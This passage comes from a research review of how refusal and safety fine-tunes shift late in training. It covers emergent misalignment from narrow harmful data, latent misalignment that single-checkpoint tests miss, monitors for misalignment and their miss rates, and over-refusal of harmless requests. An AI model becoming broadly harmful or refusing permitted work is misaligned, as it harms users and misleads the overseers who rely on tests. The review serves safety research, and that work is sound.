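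$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

After one epoch without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with $\lambda$ at 1,000 and 2.8% with $\lambda$ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of the answers were incoherent. Across six kinds of training data, setting $\lambda$ to 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% while the model still learned most of its narrow task.

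When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. In one model with $\lambda$ at 3,000, it had returned after two epochs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced the cause to features in the same part of the network or earlier that the penalty did not cover. Freezing all the later layers didn't prevent misalignment from returning. Adding newly discovered features to the penalty kept misalignment consistently lower, which supports their explanation that it had returned through features outside the original penalty.

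Here, behaviour on unfamiliar questions changed in later epochs, and a developer who tested the model only after the first would have thought the method had solved the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether repetition caused the change, because each extra epoch also added about as many updates as the first, and no comparison run used new examples. The learning rate also stayed constant in the longer runs instead of falling to zero, and constant rates did late damage in the maths experiments by Ren's group too. Ordinary safety fine-tuning has no such penalty, but it often has a similar conflict between the new training and the behaviour the developer wants to preserve.

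## What could cause a late shift, and how can the causes be told apart?

At least five processes could produce a late change in a fine-tuned model's behaviour, and a plot of behaviour against epochs will often fit several of them. The model may be replacing memorized answers with a rule, or strengthening a tendency it already had from pretraining. It may be drifting from a narrow solution to a general one that fits the data more efficiently, or losing other abilities as training continues. The change may also be gradual and look sudden only because of how researchers score it. The best evidence for drift is that models forced to misbehave on only one topic began to misbehave in general after researchers removed the constraint.

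### A new rule or an old ability

In the arithmetic networks, a rule replaced memorized answers because it could produce the same confidence with smaller weights. If the same process improved refusals, the improvement would depend on having enough different examples, and extra epochs would only give it time to happen. Paraphrases should then work better than exact repeats, because each new wording adds something to memorize, while a rule that covers a request also covers its rewordings. Stronger weight decay should usually make the change happen sooner.

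Kopiczko and colleagues suggest a different process, because repetition improved reasoning so much. They propose that many epochs draw out abilities the pretrained model already has. On this view, the model becomes confident in its own patterns of reasoning, which differ from the held-out solutions but still work on new problems. A base model's training data probably also contains many refusals, so repetition might strengthen a weak tendency to refuse in the same way. If so, the model should already refuse occasionally before fine-tuning, when a tester samples many answers. A small set of examples should be enough to strengthen this tendency, and the change should begin with the first updates.

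Some evidence suggests that the original model affects the result of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning models on narrow harmful data, Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on each test question. They used these recordings to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned models' answers would be, and the predictions accounted for 22% to 52% of the variation. But this doesn't show when the answers changed during training.

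### Drift towards a cheaper general solution

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice or to be harmful in general, and both fit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigate why training tends to produce the general solution. Soligo and Turner gave many of the experimental details in an earlier forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

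Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples made the model give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other topics didn't separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. General misalignment disappeared completely only when bad advice was diluted to a twelfth of the data, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

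What worked was a penalty on changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda \times \text{KL divergence on other topics}$$

The KL divergence measures the distance from the original model. To calculate it, Soligo and Turner had GPT-4o turn the medical examples into similar ones on topics such as finance, with both good and bad answers. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time while giving no misaligned answers to the general questions.

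With a smaller $\lambda$, some models also appeared to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the researchers scaled up the weights that fine-tuning had added. These models had learned the misalignment, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show. A safety test at one checkpoint could miss such a tendency, and further training could then make it visible.

They compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a rank-32 adapter, and a steering vector (a single vector added to the model's activations). All three acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

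To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution's lowest loss was below the narrow one's, and it typically occurred at a smaller size.

To measure stability, they mixed noise into the learned weights:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

Here $x$ is the learned solution, $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. For example, at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the noisy solution is $0.8x + 0.6y$. At any noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one.

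They then removed the penalty from narrow models and continued training. Both the steering vector and the adapters reverted to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned. The narrow solution had fitted the medical data well, but training on that data alone moved the models away from it.

This comes close to demonstrating drift, but from an artificial starting point. An ordinary run may never pass through the narrow solution, and in the medical runs by Schreiber and Goldstein, broad misalignment appeared within a few updates. Drift better fits their largest models trained on insecure code, which learned the task before broad misalignment appeared. Soligo and Turner also don't describe comparing repeated and fresh medical advice after the penalty was removed, so the reversion may need only more updates, without repetition.

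It's less clear why the general solution should fit medical data better. In the discussion under the post, a member of the team suggested that a narrow model has to detect whether each question is medical, and that its rare mistakes add a lot to its loss. As an invented example, suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. A narrow model gives it 0.9 in nine cases out of ten, but 0.01 in the tenth, when it fails to recognize a medical question. The narrow model's average probability is higher (0.81), but so is its average loss (0.56). Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and the team had not yet tested the idea.

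In a side result, training for many epochs on a tiny dataset produced narrow misalignment without any penalty. This took about four examples with a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 with a rank-32 adapter, although the rank-1 model sometimes became broadly misaligned with only five examples. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so they don't represent normal training well. But the result suggests that the number of different examples helps determine which solution is more efficient, as it did in the arithmetic networks.

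For a refusal set, the simple general solution might be to refuse anything that sounds alarming. Drift would then appear when the model, having already learned to refuse the harmful requests, started refusing harmless ones that sound similar. The drift should go in the same direction with every random seed, and training examples that contradict the general solution should slow or prevent it.

### Damage from continued updates

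A late decline may have little to do with what the examples teach. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples of a business task, in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. Scores on the task held steady or improved, but general instruction-following fell in about half of the settings. In the worst case they describe, accuracy on IFEval, which Ren's group also used to test instruction-following, fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight.

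The longer runs had more repetition and more updates, so either could be the cause. O'Neill and colleagues compared repeated and fresh examples at equal numbers of updates, and held-out loss was 16% lower on average with 10,000 fresh examples than with repeats of 5,000. They report no such comparison for instruction-following.

One eight-epoch experiment used a constant learning rate. The model's IFEval accuracy was 15%, compared with 39% when the rate decayed, although held-out loss was almost the same. Both runs repeated the data equally often, so large updates late in training probably caused some of the damage. This was a single run, but constant learning rates also did harm late in the long maths experiments.

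*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing some of the original training text into a fine-tune significantly reduced forgetting, measured by loss on general web text. If replay prevented a late decline in a safety fine-tune, that would fit the damage explanation. It would also fit drift, because replay holds the model close to its original behaviour on other topics, much like the penalty that prevented general misalignment.

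Training on harmless data separates the two better. If ordinary questions and answers cause the same decline after the same number of updates, the refusals are not the cause. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments show why this control matters. Models with better alignment at the start lost more of it when trained on insecure code (correlation −0.60), but starting alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of a model (correlation −0.15). The researchers suggest that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

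### A late gain that came from overtraining

Side effects of overtraining can also look like an improvement. An adversarial attack on an image classifier makes small changes to a picture to make the network misclassify it. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports that networks became resistant to such attacks long after their accuracy on ordinary test images had levelled off. In one run, the gain began after about 10,000 updates, and by 200,000 the network did almost as well on attacked images as on ordinary ones. The paper calls this delayed robustness and describes it as a form of grokking.

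Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the late gain in robustness and found that the network had mostly just become harder to attack with the original method, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD follows the gradient of the loss towards a picture that the network gets wrong. Their main network trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits for up to 10 million updates in batches of 200, which is two million epochs. It was much less robust to AutoAttack+, a stronger collection of attacks, than to PGD.

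One cause of the late gain was rounding. With the usual classification loss, training keeps widening the gap between the network's score for the right answer and its scores for the others. Once the gap is around 100, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of a wrong answer to exactly zero, and the attack loses the gradient it needs. Rescaling the scores before the attack restored the gradient and greatly reduced accuracy on attacked digits. Training with 64-bit arithmetic prevented the late gain in this network.

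A related problem came from Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts each weight by

$$\text{step} = \frac{\gamma\, m}{\sqrt{v} + \delta}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\delta$ is a small constant. Suppose the gradient has shrunk to a steady one millionth because the network has fitted its data. With the usual $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$, the step is still $0.99\gamma$, almost full size. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$ it is about $0.01\gamma$.

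In runs with a squared-error loss and the usual $\delta$, the training loss became unstable and many neurons stopped responding to any training image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell while resistance to PGD improved. Raising $\delta$ to $10^{-4}$ prevented the instability and the late gain, as did using AMSGrad, a version of Adam that stops the steps from growing again as gradients shrink.

The pattern was similar in a larger network trained on colour photographs. 64-bit arithmetic only delayed the apparent gain there, but the stronger attacks left the network with almost no correct answers. Higher precision helps grokking but prevented or delayed the late change in these experiments, which is a good reason to treat them as different processes.

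Some of the digit networks kept a little robustness under the stronger attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues think either the attacks were still too weak or the unstable training had pushed the networks towards a simpler solution with fewer active neurons.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss late robustness altogether. Robustness still rose late under AutoAttack in a digit classifier, a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, and the language model Pythia-160M during pretraining. The rise coincided with the growth of a few extremely large values inside the network. Setting the four largest to zero in the GPT model cut the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random values lowered it only to 57%.

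However, removing the large values cut the GPT model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so the intervention did more than remove robustness. The attacks were also weaker in one respect, since they could change the digits only half as much as in the other study. Whether a real late gain remains may therefore depend on the network and the size of the attack.

A refusal fine-tune of 1,000 updates is unlikely to reach the extremes of the digit experiments, but the same checks are useful. If harmful answers become rarer late in a run, a tester can try stronger jailbreaks and repeat the run with smaller late updates. An improvement that disappears under either check is weak evidence that the model has learned a better policy.

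### When the score makes a change look sudden

A model can improve steadily while its test score jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about larger and larger models, but the arithmetic applies equally to later and later checkpoints. If a test requires every token of an answer to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, its chance of passing with an answer of $L$ tokens is about

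$$p^L$$

This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which isn't true of language models, but the formula roughly matched the results that Schaeffer and colleagues examined. For a 50-token answer, it gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 3.5 | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60% |

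Accuracy per token rises by the same amount at each step, but the chance of a fully correct answer rises by two percentage points at the first step and 47 at the last. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 20 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.93 has a 58% chance of getting none fully right, so the ability could easily seem absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the jumps in accuracy became smooth improvements. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models were already above chance. In a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported sudden abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

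A refusal doesn't have to match a reference word for word, so the 50-token example doesn't apply directly. But refusal tests also have thresholds. As in the over-refusal experiments, a model's tendency to refuse can grow for a while before it refuses more often. Ren's group counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the maximum harmfulness score of 5, so a rise in average harm from 2 to 4 could go unnoticed.

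Some jumps still appear when performance is scored differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure based on loss.

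They saw the same thing in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its top layer with 80 different seeds and trained each copy on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With 5% multiple-choice questions, most copies failed to learn the format, and with more than 20%, all of them learned it.

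The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another case, in which models' knowledge of invented biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the mix of training data, even when researchers measured it by held-out loss. None of these experiments tracks epochs on a fixed dataset, but they show that some jumps remain even with graded scores and that one run may not represent the others. Averaging runs can also hide real jumps, because runs that each change abruptly at different epochs can produce a smooth average.

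### An experiment that would separate the causes

The core of the experiment would be a set of runs with the same number of updates and different amounts of repetition. With batches of 16, these would all take 1,000 updates:

| Different requests | Wordings of each | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 16,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
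| 250 | 64 | 1 | 1,000 |

Each smaller set would be a subset of the next larger one, as in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues. A language model could write most of the requests and answers, and people could check a sample. All the sets would contain the same share of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers.

In the last run, the model trains on 16,000 different texts, made by rewording 250 requests and their answers. If the result is like that of the run that repeats 250 examples word for word, the shift depends on how many different requests the model trains on. If it is closer to that of the run with 16,000 different requests, the repeated wording caused the shift.

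Every run would need a harmless counterpart, with ordinary questions and answers of similar length. Length matters because Rao and colleagues found that a difference in answer length explained most of an apparently instant recovery from misalignment.

Each of these would run once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one, starting from the same peak. Checkpoints from the constant run are easier to compare because the step size doesn't change. Researchers could also branch off from a few checkpoints and lower the rate to zero over 50 updates to see how a model that finished training there would behave.

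Two seeds are too few if some runs can shift late while others don't. If a late shift happens in half of all runs, two seeds would agree half the time, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the shift always or never happens. With five seeds, the chance that all of them agree falls to about 6%.

About 20 checkpoints per run should be enough if they are close together early on and around the point where the model has nearly fitted its training examples. For a refusal set, accuracy on the opening tokens of the answers would be a good way to find that point. Fewer checkpoints may be enough for choosing a model. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that its comparison of two ways to choose a checkpoint gave the same result with an average of about five checkpoints per run as with about 14. Timing a shift takes more checkpoints because the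 gap between them limits how precisely its start can be located.

At each checkpoint, researchers would measure the refusal rate, the probability that a response starts with a refusal, and the average harmfulness of sampled answers. The test prompts should include harmful requests in unfamiliar formats, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and ordinary tasks. Several hundred of each would be better than a few dozen, because much of the apparent advantage of some schedules disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used larger tests.

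The results would then favour some causes over others:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule replaces memorized answers | Late improvement with many different requests but not with 250 | 250 exact repeats do as well as 16,000 requests |
| Repetition strengthens an existing tendency | A small repeated set is enough, and the original model sometimes behaves this way | The behaviour never appears in a large sample of the original model's answers |
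| Drift to a general solution | Refusals spread late to look-alikes with every seed | A model that refuses only harmful requests stays that way with further training |
| Damage from updates | Harmless data causes the same decline, and smaller late updates reduce it | Only the refusal data causes the decline |
| The score creates the jump | Graded measures change steadily from the start | Graded measures also turn late in individual runs |

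Drift is worth an extra test, based on how Soligo and Turner removed the penalty. Researchers would first train a model to refuse harmful requests while penalizing any change in its answers to harmless look-alikes. They would then remove the penalty and continue training separate copies on the same refusals, new refusals, or harmless data. If over-refusal grew in both copies trained on refusals but not in the one trained on harmless data, that would be good evidence for drift and would show that drift doesn't require repetition.

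The main experiment would take 100 runs, covering five datasets, two schedules, five seeds, and both refusal and harmless versions. The runs would process 1.6 million examples in total, as many as about 31 of the longest runs by Kopiczko and colleagues, though refusals are much shorter than reasoning traces. Testing would be the larger job, requiring two million answers at 1,000 prompts per checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than one million.

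### Controls that existing studies lack

The main studies each have some of these controls:

| Study | Repetition separated from updates | Several checkpoints in one run | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopiczko and colleagues | yes | no | one listed seed, no refusal tests |
| Ren and colleagues | in one comparison | yes | no safety tests in that comparison |
| O'Neill and colleagues | for held-out loss only | no | one run with a constant rate, no refusal tests |
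| Schreiber and Goldstein | no, single epoch | yes | two seeds, and a significance threshold that can make onset look late |
| Paulo and colleagues | yes | no | no repeated run on a random 1% of the data |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | no | yes | three epochs, no comparison with training fit |

None of these studies tests paraphrases in place of exact repeats, and none varies the number of epochs and the number of unique examples independently on a refusal dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code runs are the best control in this group for the content of the training data. The studies that tracked refusals over several epochs had no matching run on harmless data alone, so they can't show how much of the later change would have happened with any fine-tuning.

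## How long should a small safety fine-tune run, and which checkpoint should be kept?

Nobody has yet found the best number of epochs for a refusal dataset, so developers have to test for it. The evidence supports choosing the run length based on the model's behaviour on unfamiliar requests, averaged over several seeds, and then keeping the last checkpoint of a run planned for that length. Loss and memorization are easier to measure, but relying on either can lead a developer to stop at the wrong time.

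### Held-out loss and token accuracy

Choosing a checkpoint by held-out loss usually means stopping too early. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tunes models to act as question-answering agents. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint that completed the most tasks always came from epoch 3 or later. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which covers 75 runs on maths and common-sense questions, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss resulted in accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower than keeping the last one.

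*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives a partial explanation, based on pretraining. As ordinary language models repeated their training text, held-out loss rose, but on multiple-choice questions the gap in loss between the right option and the others kept widening. For example, suppose the loss on the right option rises from 2.0 to 2.4 while the loss on the best wrong option rises from 2.5 to 4.0. The model has become worse at predicting the right answer's wording, but it now gives that answer about 5 times the probability of the best wrong one, up from 1.6 times.

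Kopiczko and colleagues recommend training until token accuracy on the training examples reaches its maximum. In their runs, however, this accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. After 16 epochs it was nearly perfect with both 200 and 3,200 examples. It can therefore show that further passes have little left to fit, but not whether the dataset is varied enough. Qwen3-4B did best at 96% token accuracy, so waiting for the maximum would have been a mistake for that model.

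### Stopping at the first signs of memorization

A developer could also stop training when the model begins to reproduce its training examples word for word. Slack and Al Moubayed, in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), tested this as a way to protect private or copyrighted text. They fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight epochs, on at most 5,000 examples from each of 11 datasets.

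In this study, an example counts as memorized if the model, given 12, 16 or 20 of its tokens, reproduces the next 20 exactly. A softer score measures the share of four-, five- and six-token phrases from the true continuation that appear anywhere in the model's output. In the epoch before the model memorized them, examples usually had a higher phrase score than examples it never memorized, so the score works as an early warning.

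Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before held-out loss or task performance was at its best. Slack and Al Moubayed therefore tried stopping when the average phrase score on the training set passed 20 out of 100. They compared this with two changes to the loss. One penalizes the model for becoming much more confident in a phrase than the original model was:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_g \max\left(0,\; p(g) - p_0(g) - \tau\right)^2$$

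Here $p(g)$ is the probability of phrase $g$ under the fine-tuned model, $p_0(g)$ is its probability under the original, and $\tau$ is the increase allowed without a penalty. The other, called Goldfish loss, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. The table averages the results over six of the models.

| Method | Examples memorized | Task score lost |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary stopping rules | 18.4% | none |
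| stop at a phrase score of 20 | 8.3% | 7.8 points |
| phrase penalty | 5.5% | 5.0 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2 points |

Stopping early lowered performance by nearly eight points, a large drop that is described as minimal in the paper's abstract. Both changes to the loss function left less memorization than early stopping did and reduced performance by less.

This rule conflicts with the advice from reasoning training. If errors on different tokens were independent, a model with token accuracy $p$ would reproduce 20 tokens in a row with probability $p^{20}$. For Olmo3-7B in the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, this estimate is 0.4% after one epoch, 3% after four, 20% after eight and 67% after 16. Average accuracy on the reasoning tests was 11 points higher in the 16-epoch run than in the four-epoch run, so stopping when copying began rising sharply would probably have lost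 much of that gain.

The rule also fits refusals poorly. Many refusals are shorter than 20 tokens, and if a dataset uses a few stock sentences, the model will reproduce them all almost immediately without having memorized any requests. The phrase penalty would work against the intended change, because the developer wants the model to become much more confident in phrases such as "I can't help with that". Slack and Al Moubayed did not measure safety behaviour. Their method makes sense for a safety dataset that contains private material, such as real reports of abuse, but it is not a good general way to judge when a model has learned to refuse well enough.

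### Answer length, task scores and wider tests

Answer length is easy to track and was very informative in reasoning training. On harmful requests it won't help much, because refusals are short from the start. Length on ordinary requests is more useful, since a sudden drop could mean that refusals are spreading to them. But length alone isn't enough to tell a refusal from a concise answer.

A score on the trained task measures something closer to what the developer wants, but a single score can miss a serious side effect. *Command-V* (2025) trained a refusal adapter for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. The finished adapter cut the success rate of attacks from 31.3% to 12.2%, but an intermediate checkpoint had reached 5.65%. With 2,000 test prompts, the standard error is below one point, so sampling noise in the prompts can't explain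 the difference. However, the attack rate alone can't distinguish a better checkpoint from one that just refused more of everything.

The second possibility is a real concern. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, starting from a pool of about 40,000 prompts. After four epochs, the training transferred very well to a broader set of harm tests, where unsafe responses fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 2%.

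Combining the two measures into one number still requires the developer to choose how much weight each one gets. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) uses a weighted average of a safety score and an over-refusal score, where lower is better. With equal weights, the Qwen3-8B results would average 0.14 before training and 0.37 after, so the original model would score better. That would reverse if safety had more than about 73% of the weight. Because the weight can change which checkpoint is kept, it is clearer to set a separate limit for each behaviour.

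Honesty also needs its own test, because broad misalignment and a decline in truthfulness don't always occur together. Schreiber and Goldstein found one or both in 15 cases after training on insecure code, but only five cases showed both.

### Train to memorization, or stop before the peak?

The reasoning results favour training until the model has memorized its examples, but some of the misalignment results favour stopping while the model is still getting better at its task. Much of this conflict arises because the experiments had different goals. Developers training a model to reason want the habits in the examples to spread as widely as possible, whereas the insecure-code experiments aimed to teach a narrow skill without any spread. A safety fine-tune needs limited spread, since refusals should extend to new harmful requests but not to harmless ones.

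Whether more training helps depends on the quality of the data. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions by a capable model, four times as many updates raised the best share of problems solved at least once from 55.0% to 66.6%. With solutions by a much weaker model, the same increase in updates lowered it from 54.0% to 49.5%. Extra passes over careful, varied refusals might therefore help, while extra passes over stock refusals with few harmless counterexamples would mostly strengthen a crude habit of refusing.

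The right number of epochs also depends on the behaviour being trained. A long chain of reasoning takes thousands of reasonable choices in a row, so a model can keep benefiting from greater confidence as training continues. Whether it refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens, which it may learn to predict early. A safety dataset with long, reasoned answers could therefore justify more epochs than one with single-sentence refusals.

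Early stopping is more likely to protect behaviours that are far from the training data. It often prevented general misalignment in models trained on insecure code, which is far from the test questions, but not in models trained on medical advice, which is closer. Harmless requests that look harmful are very close to harmful ones, so over-refusal will probably grow along with the refusals the developer wants, and an earlier checkpoint will have less of both. Early stopping has a better chance of preserving honesty and general ability, which are further from the refusal data. These predictions about refusal training are inferred from the misalignment experiments, because nobody has tested all these behaviours over a long refusal fine-tune.

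### Penalties and mixed-in data

A lower learning rate is the simplest alternative to stopping early, and it worked well for GPT-4o on insecure code. It needs no access to checkpoints, but it may also slow learning of the intended behaviour.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several more narrowly targeted changes to training that a company could make when customers fine-tune its models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. They aimed to prevent general misalignment while still letting the model learn from the customer's data.

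- A KL penalty holds the model's predictions on the training examples close to those of the original model.
- Random mixing adds 5% ordinary, harmless instructions with good answers.
- Selected mixing adds the same amount, but chooses examples that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the original model does. It leaves out refusals, which had made answers to general questions less coherent.
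- Preventive steering adds an "evil" vector to the model's activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move in that direction.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The instruction is absent afterwards.

The first three result columns below are averages over the four harmful datasets. The last column shows accuracy after separate training on algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings.

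| Method | Misaligned general answers | Incoherent general answers | Bad answers on the trained task | Swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| random mixing | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| selected mixing | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% |
| preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |

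The KL penalty prevented most misalignment and kept answers coherent, but it also stopped the model from learning anything that differed sharply from its existing behavior. This drawback depends on the task, since the penalty slightly improved results on questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little ability. Preventive steering worked well here but badly in reinforcement learning, where the strength used above cut accuracy on school maths from 91% to 38%.

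Selected mixing gave the best overall balance. It takes 5% more training, and the original model and several misaligned ones must first score every candidate example once. Random mixing is simpler, but answers became less coherent as the researchers added more data. This didn't happen when the original model wrote the answers to the added prompts. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, adding 5% more data was less effective, and selected mixing left 8% of general answers misaligned after training on medical advice. Adding 50% reduced misalignment much further.

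Most of these figures come from single runs, and every run lasted one epoch. The lack of longer runs matters because the feature penalty tested by Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked successful after one epoch but gradually failed with further training. A developer who adds a defence still has to test later checkpoints.

For a refusal fine-tune, a KL penalty on changes in other topics, as Soligo and Turner used, works better than one on the training data itself. Kaczér and colleagues used the latter, which on a refusal set would directly penalize the new refusals. The penalty would instead cover ordinary questions and harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, as long as the original model answers them well.

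### More variety in place of more passes

When a model refuses harmless requests, adding new examples seems more useful than training for more epochs. Xue and colleagues reduced over-refusal much more with a few matched harmless examples than with many general instructions. It is also easy to vary the refusals. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws them from 20 templates to avoid overfitting to one wording, and uses two harmless examples for each harmful one.

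Automatic methods for producing examples can remove the ones that matter most. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* had a model answer each harmless prompt that resembled a jailbreak four times, and kept the prompt if at least one answer wasn't a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If those refusals had been spread evenly across prompts, 99.9% would have survived, but only 91% did. The missing 9% were therefore prompts the model refused consistently, which are probably the ones it most needed to learn from.

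The same thing can happen with harmful prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, a single attempt to generate training answers failed for 8,009 prompts, a fifth of the pool, while a method called Escalate left only 79 prompts without an answer. With 1,000 examples, it is practical to write answers by hand for the prompts where generation fails.

### Monitoring activations and weights

Behavioural tests take time, so researchers have looked for faster warnings inside the model. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Fierro and Roger (2025) found that the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights can reveal emergent misalignment during training, without any test of the model's answers. The measure is a cosine similarity:

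$$\text{similarity}_t = \cos\left(\theta_t - \theta_0,\; d\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta_t$ is the weights at update $t$, and $d$ is a known direction of misalignment. One way to get such a direction is to fine-tune a model towards a behaviour and separately towards its opposite, then subtract one set of weight changes from the other. So far the evidence comes only from models with about 7 billion parameters.

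The direction of the change seems to matter much more than its size. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method based on activations. For each of seven traits, including honesty and harmlessness, the researchers found a direction by comparing the model's activations under system prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. Every 10 updates, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A small statistical model, calibrated on earlier fine-tunes, then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from those distances.

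A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Of 217 dangerous checkpoints from new datasets, the seven-trait monitor missed 1.8%. A monitor based on training loss missed 47%, and one based on the overall size of the LoRA weight change missed 50%.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavioural test did, 16 at the same checkpoint and four later. It also has to be calibrated for the model in use. On Qwen2.5-14B, a version calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16%. The monitor failed on models that were misaligned at the start.

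Nghiem and colleagues have not tested it for over-refusal. Calibrating it for that purpose might be worthwhile for a developer who fine-tunes the same model every month, but for a single run on 1,000 refusals, testing the model's answers is easier.

### A procedure for 1,000 refusals

The biggest risk in comparing many checkpoints is choosing one that scored well by chance. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured this by splitting the test questions in half. The checkpoint with the best score on one half beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. Using about 310 questions instead of 32 to select the checkpoint raised the chosen checkpoint's score by 0.3 points in the maths runs, but still gave no clear advantage over keeping the last checkpoint.

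Those tests measured ability, and the last checkpoint could be a bad choice if over-refusal grew late in a run. The procedure below therefore uses checkpoints to choose the run length, then trains new models for that length.

1. Assemble the data. Pair the 1,000 harmful requests and their refusals with 2,000 harmless requests and helpful answers, about half of them closely matched to the harmful ones. There is good evidence for the matching, but the exact proportions are a judgement.

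2. Prepare the tests before training. Collect 1,000 prompts of each of four kinds: harmful requests on topics and in formats absent from the training data, harmless look-alikes, questions that test honesty, and general tasks that include instruction-following. Use half of each set to choose the run length and lock the other half away. Experiments support separate measurements and fresh test items, while the number of prompts is a compromise between precision and cost.

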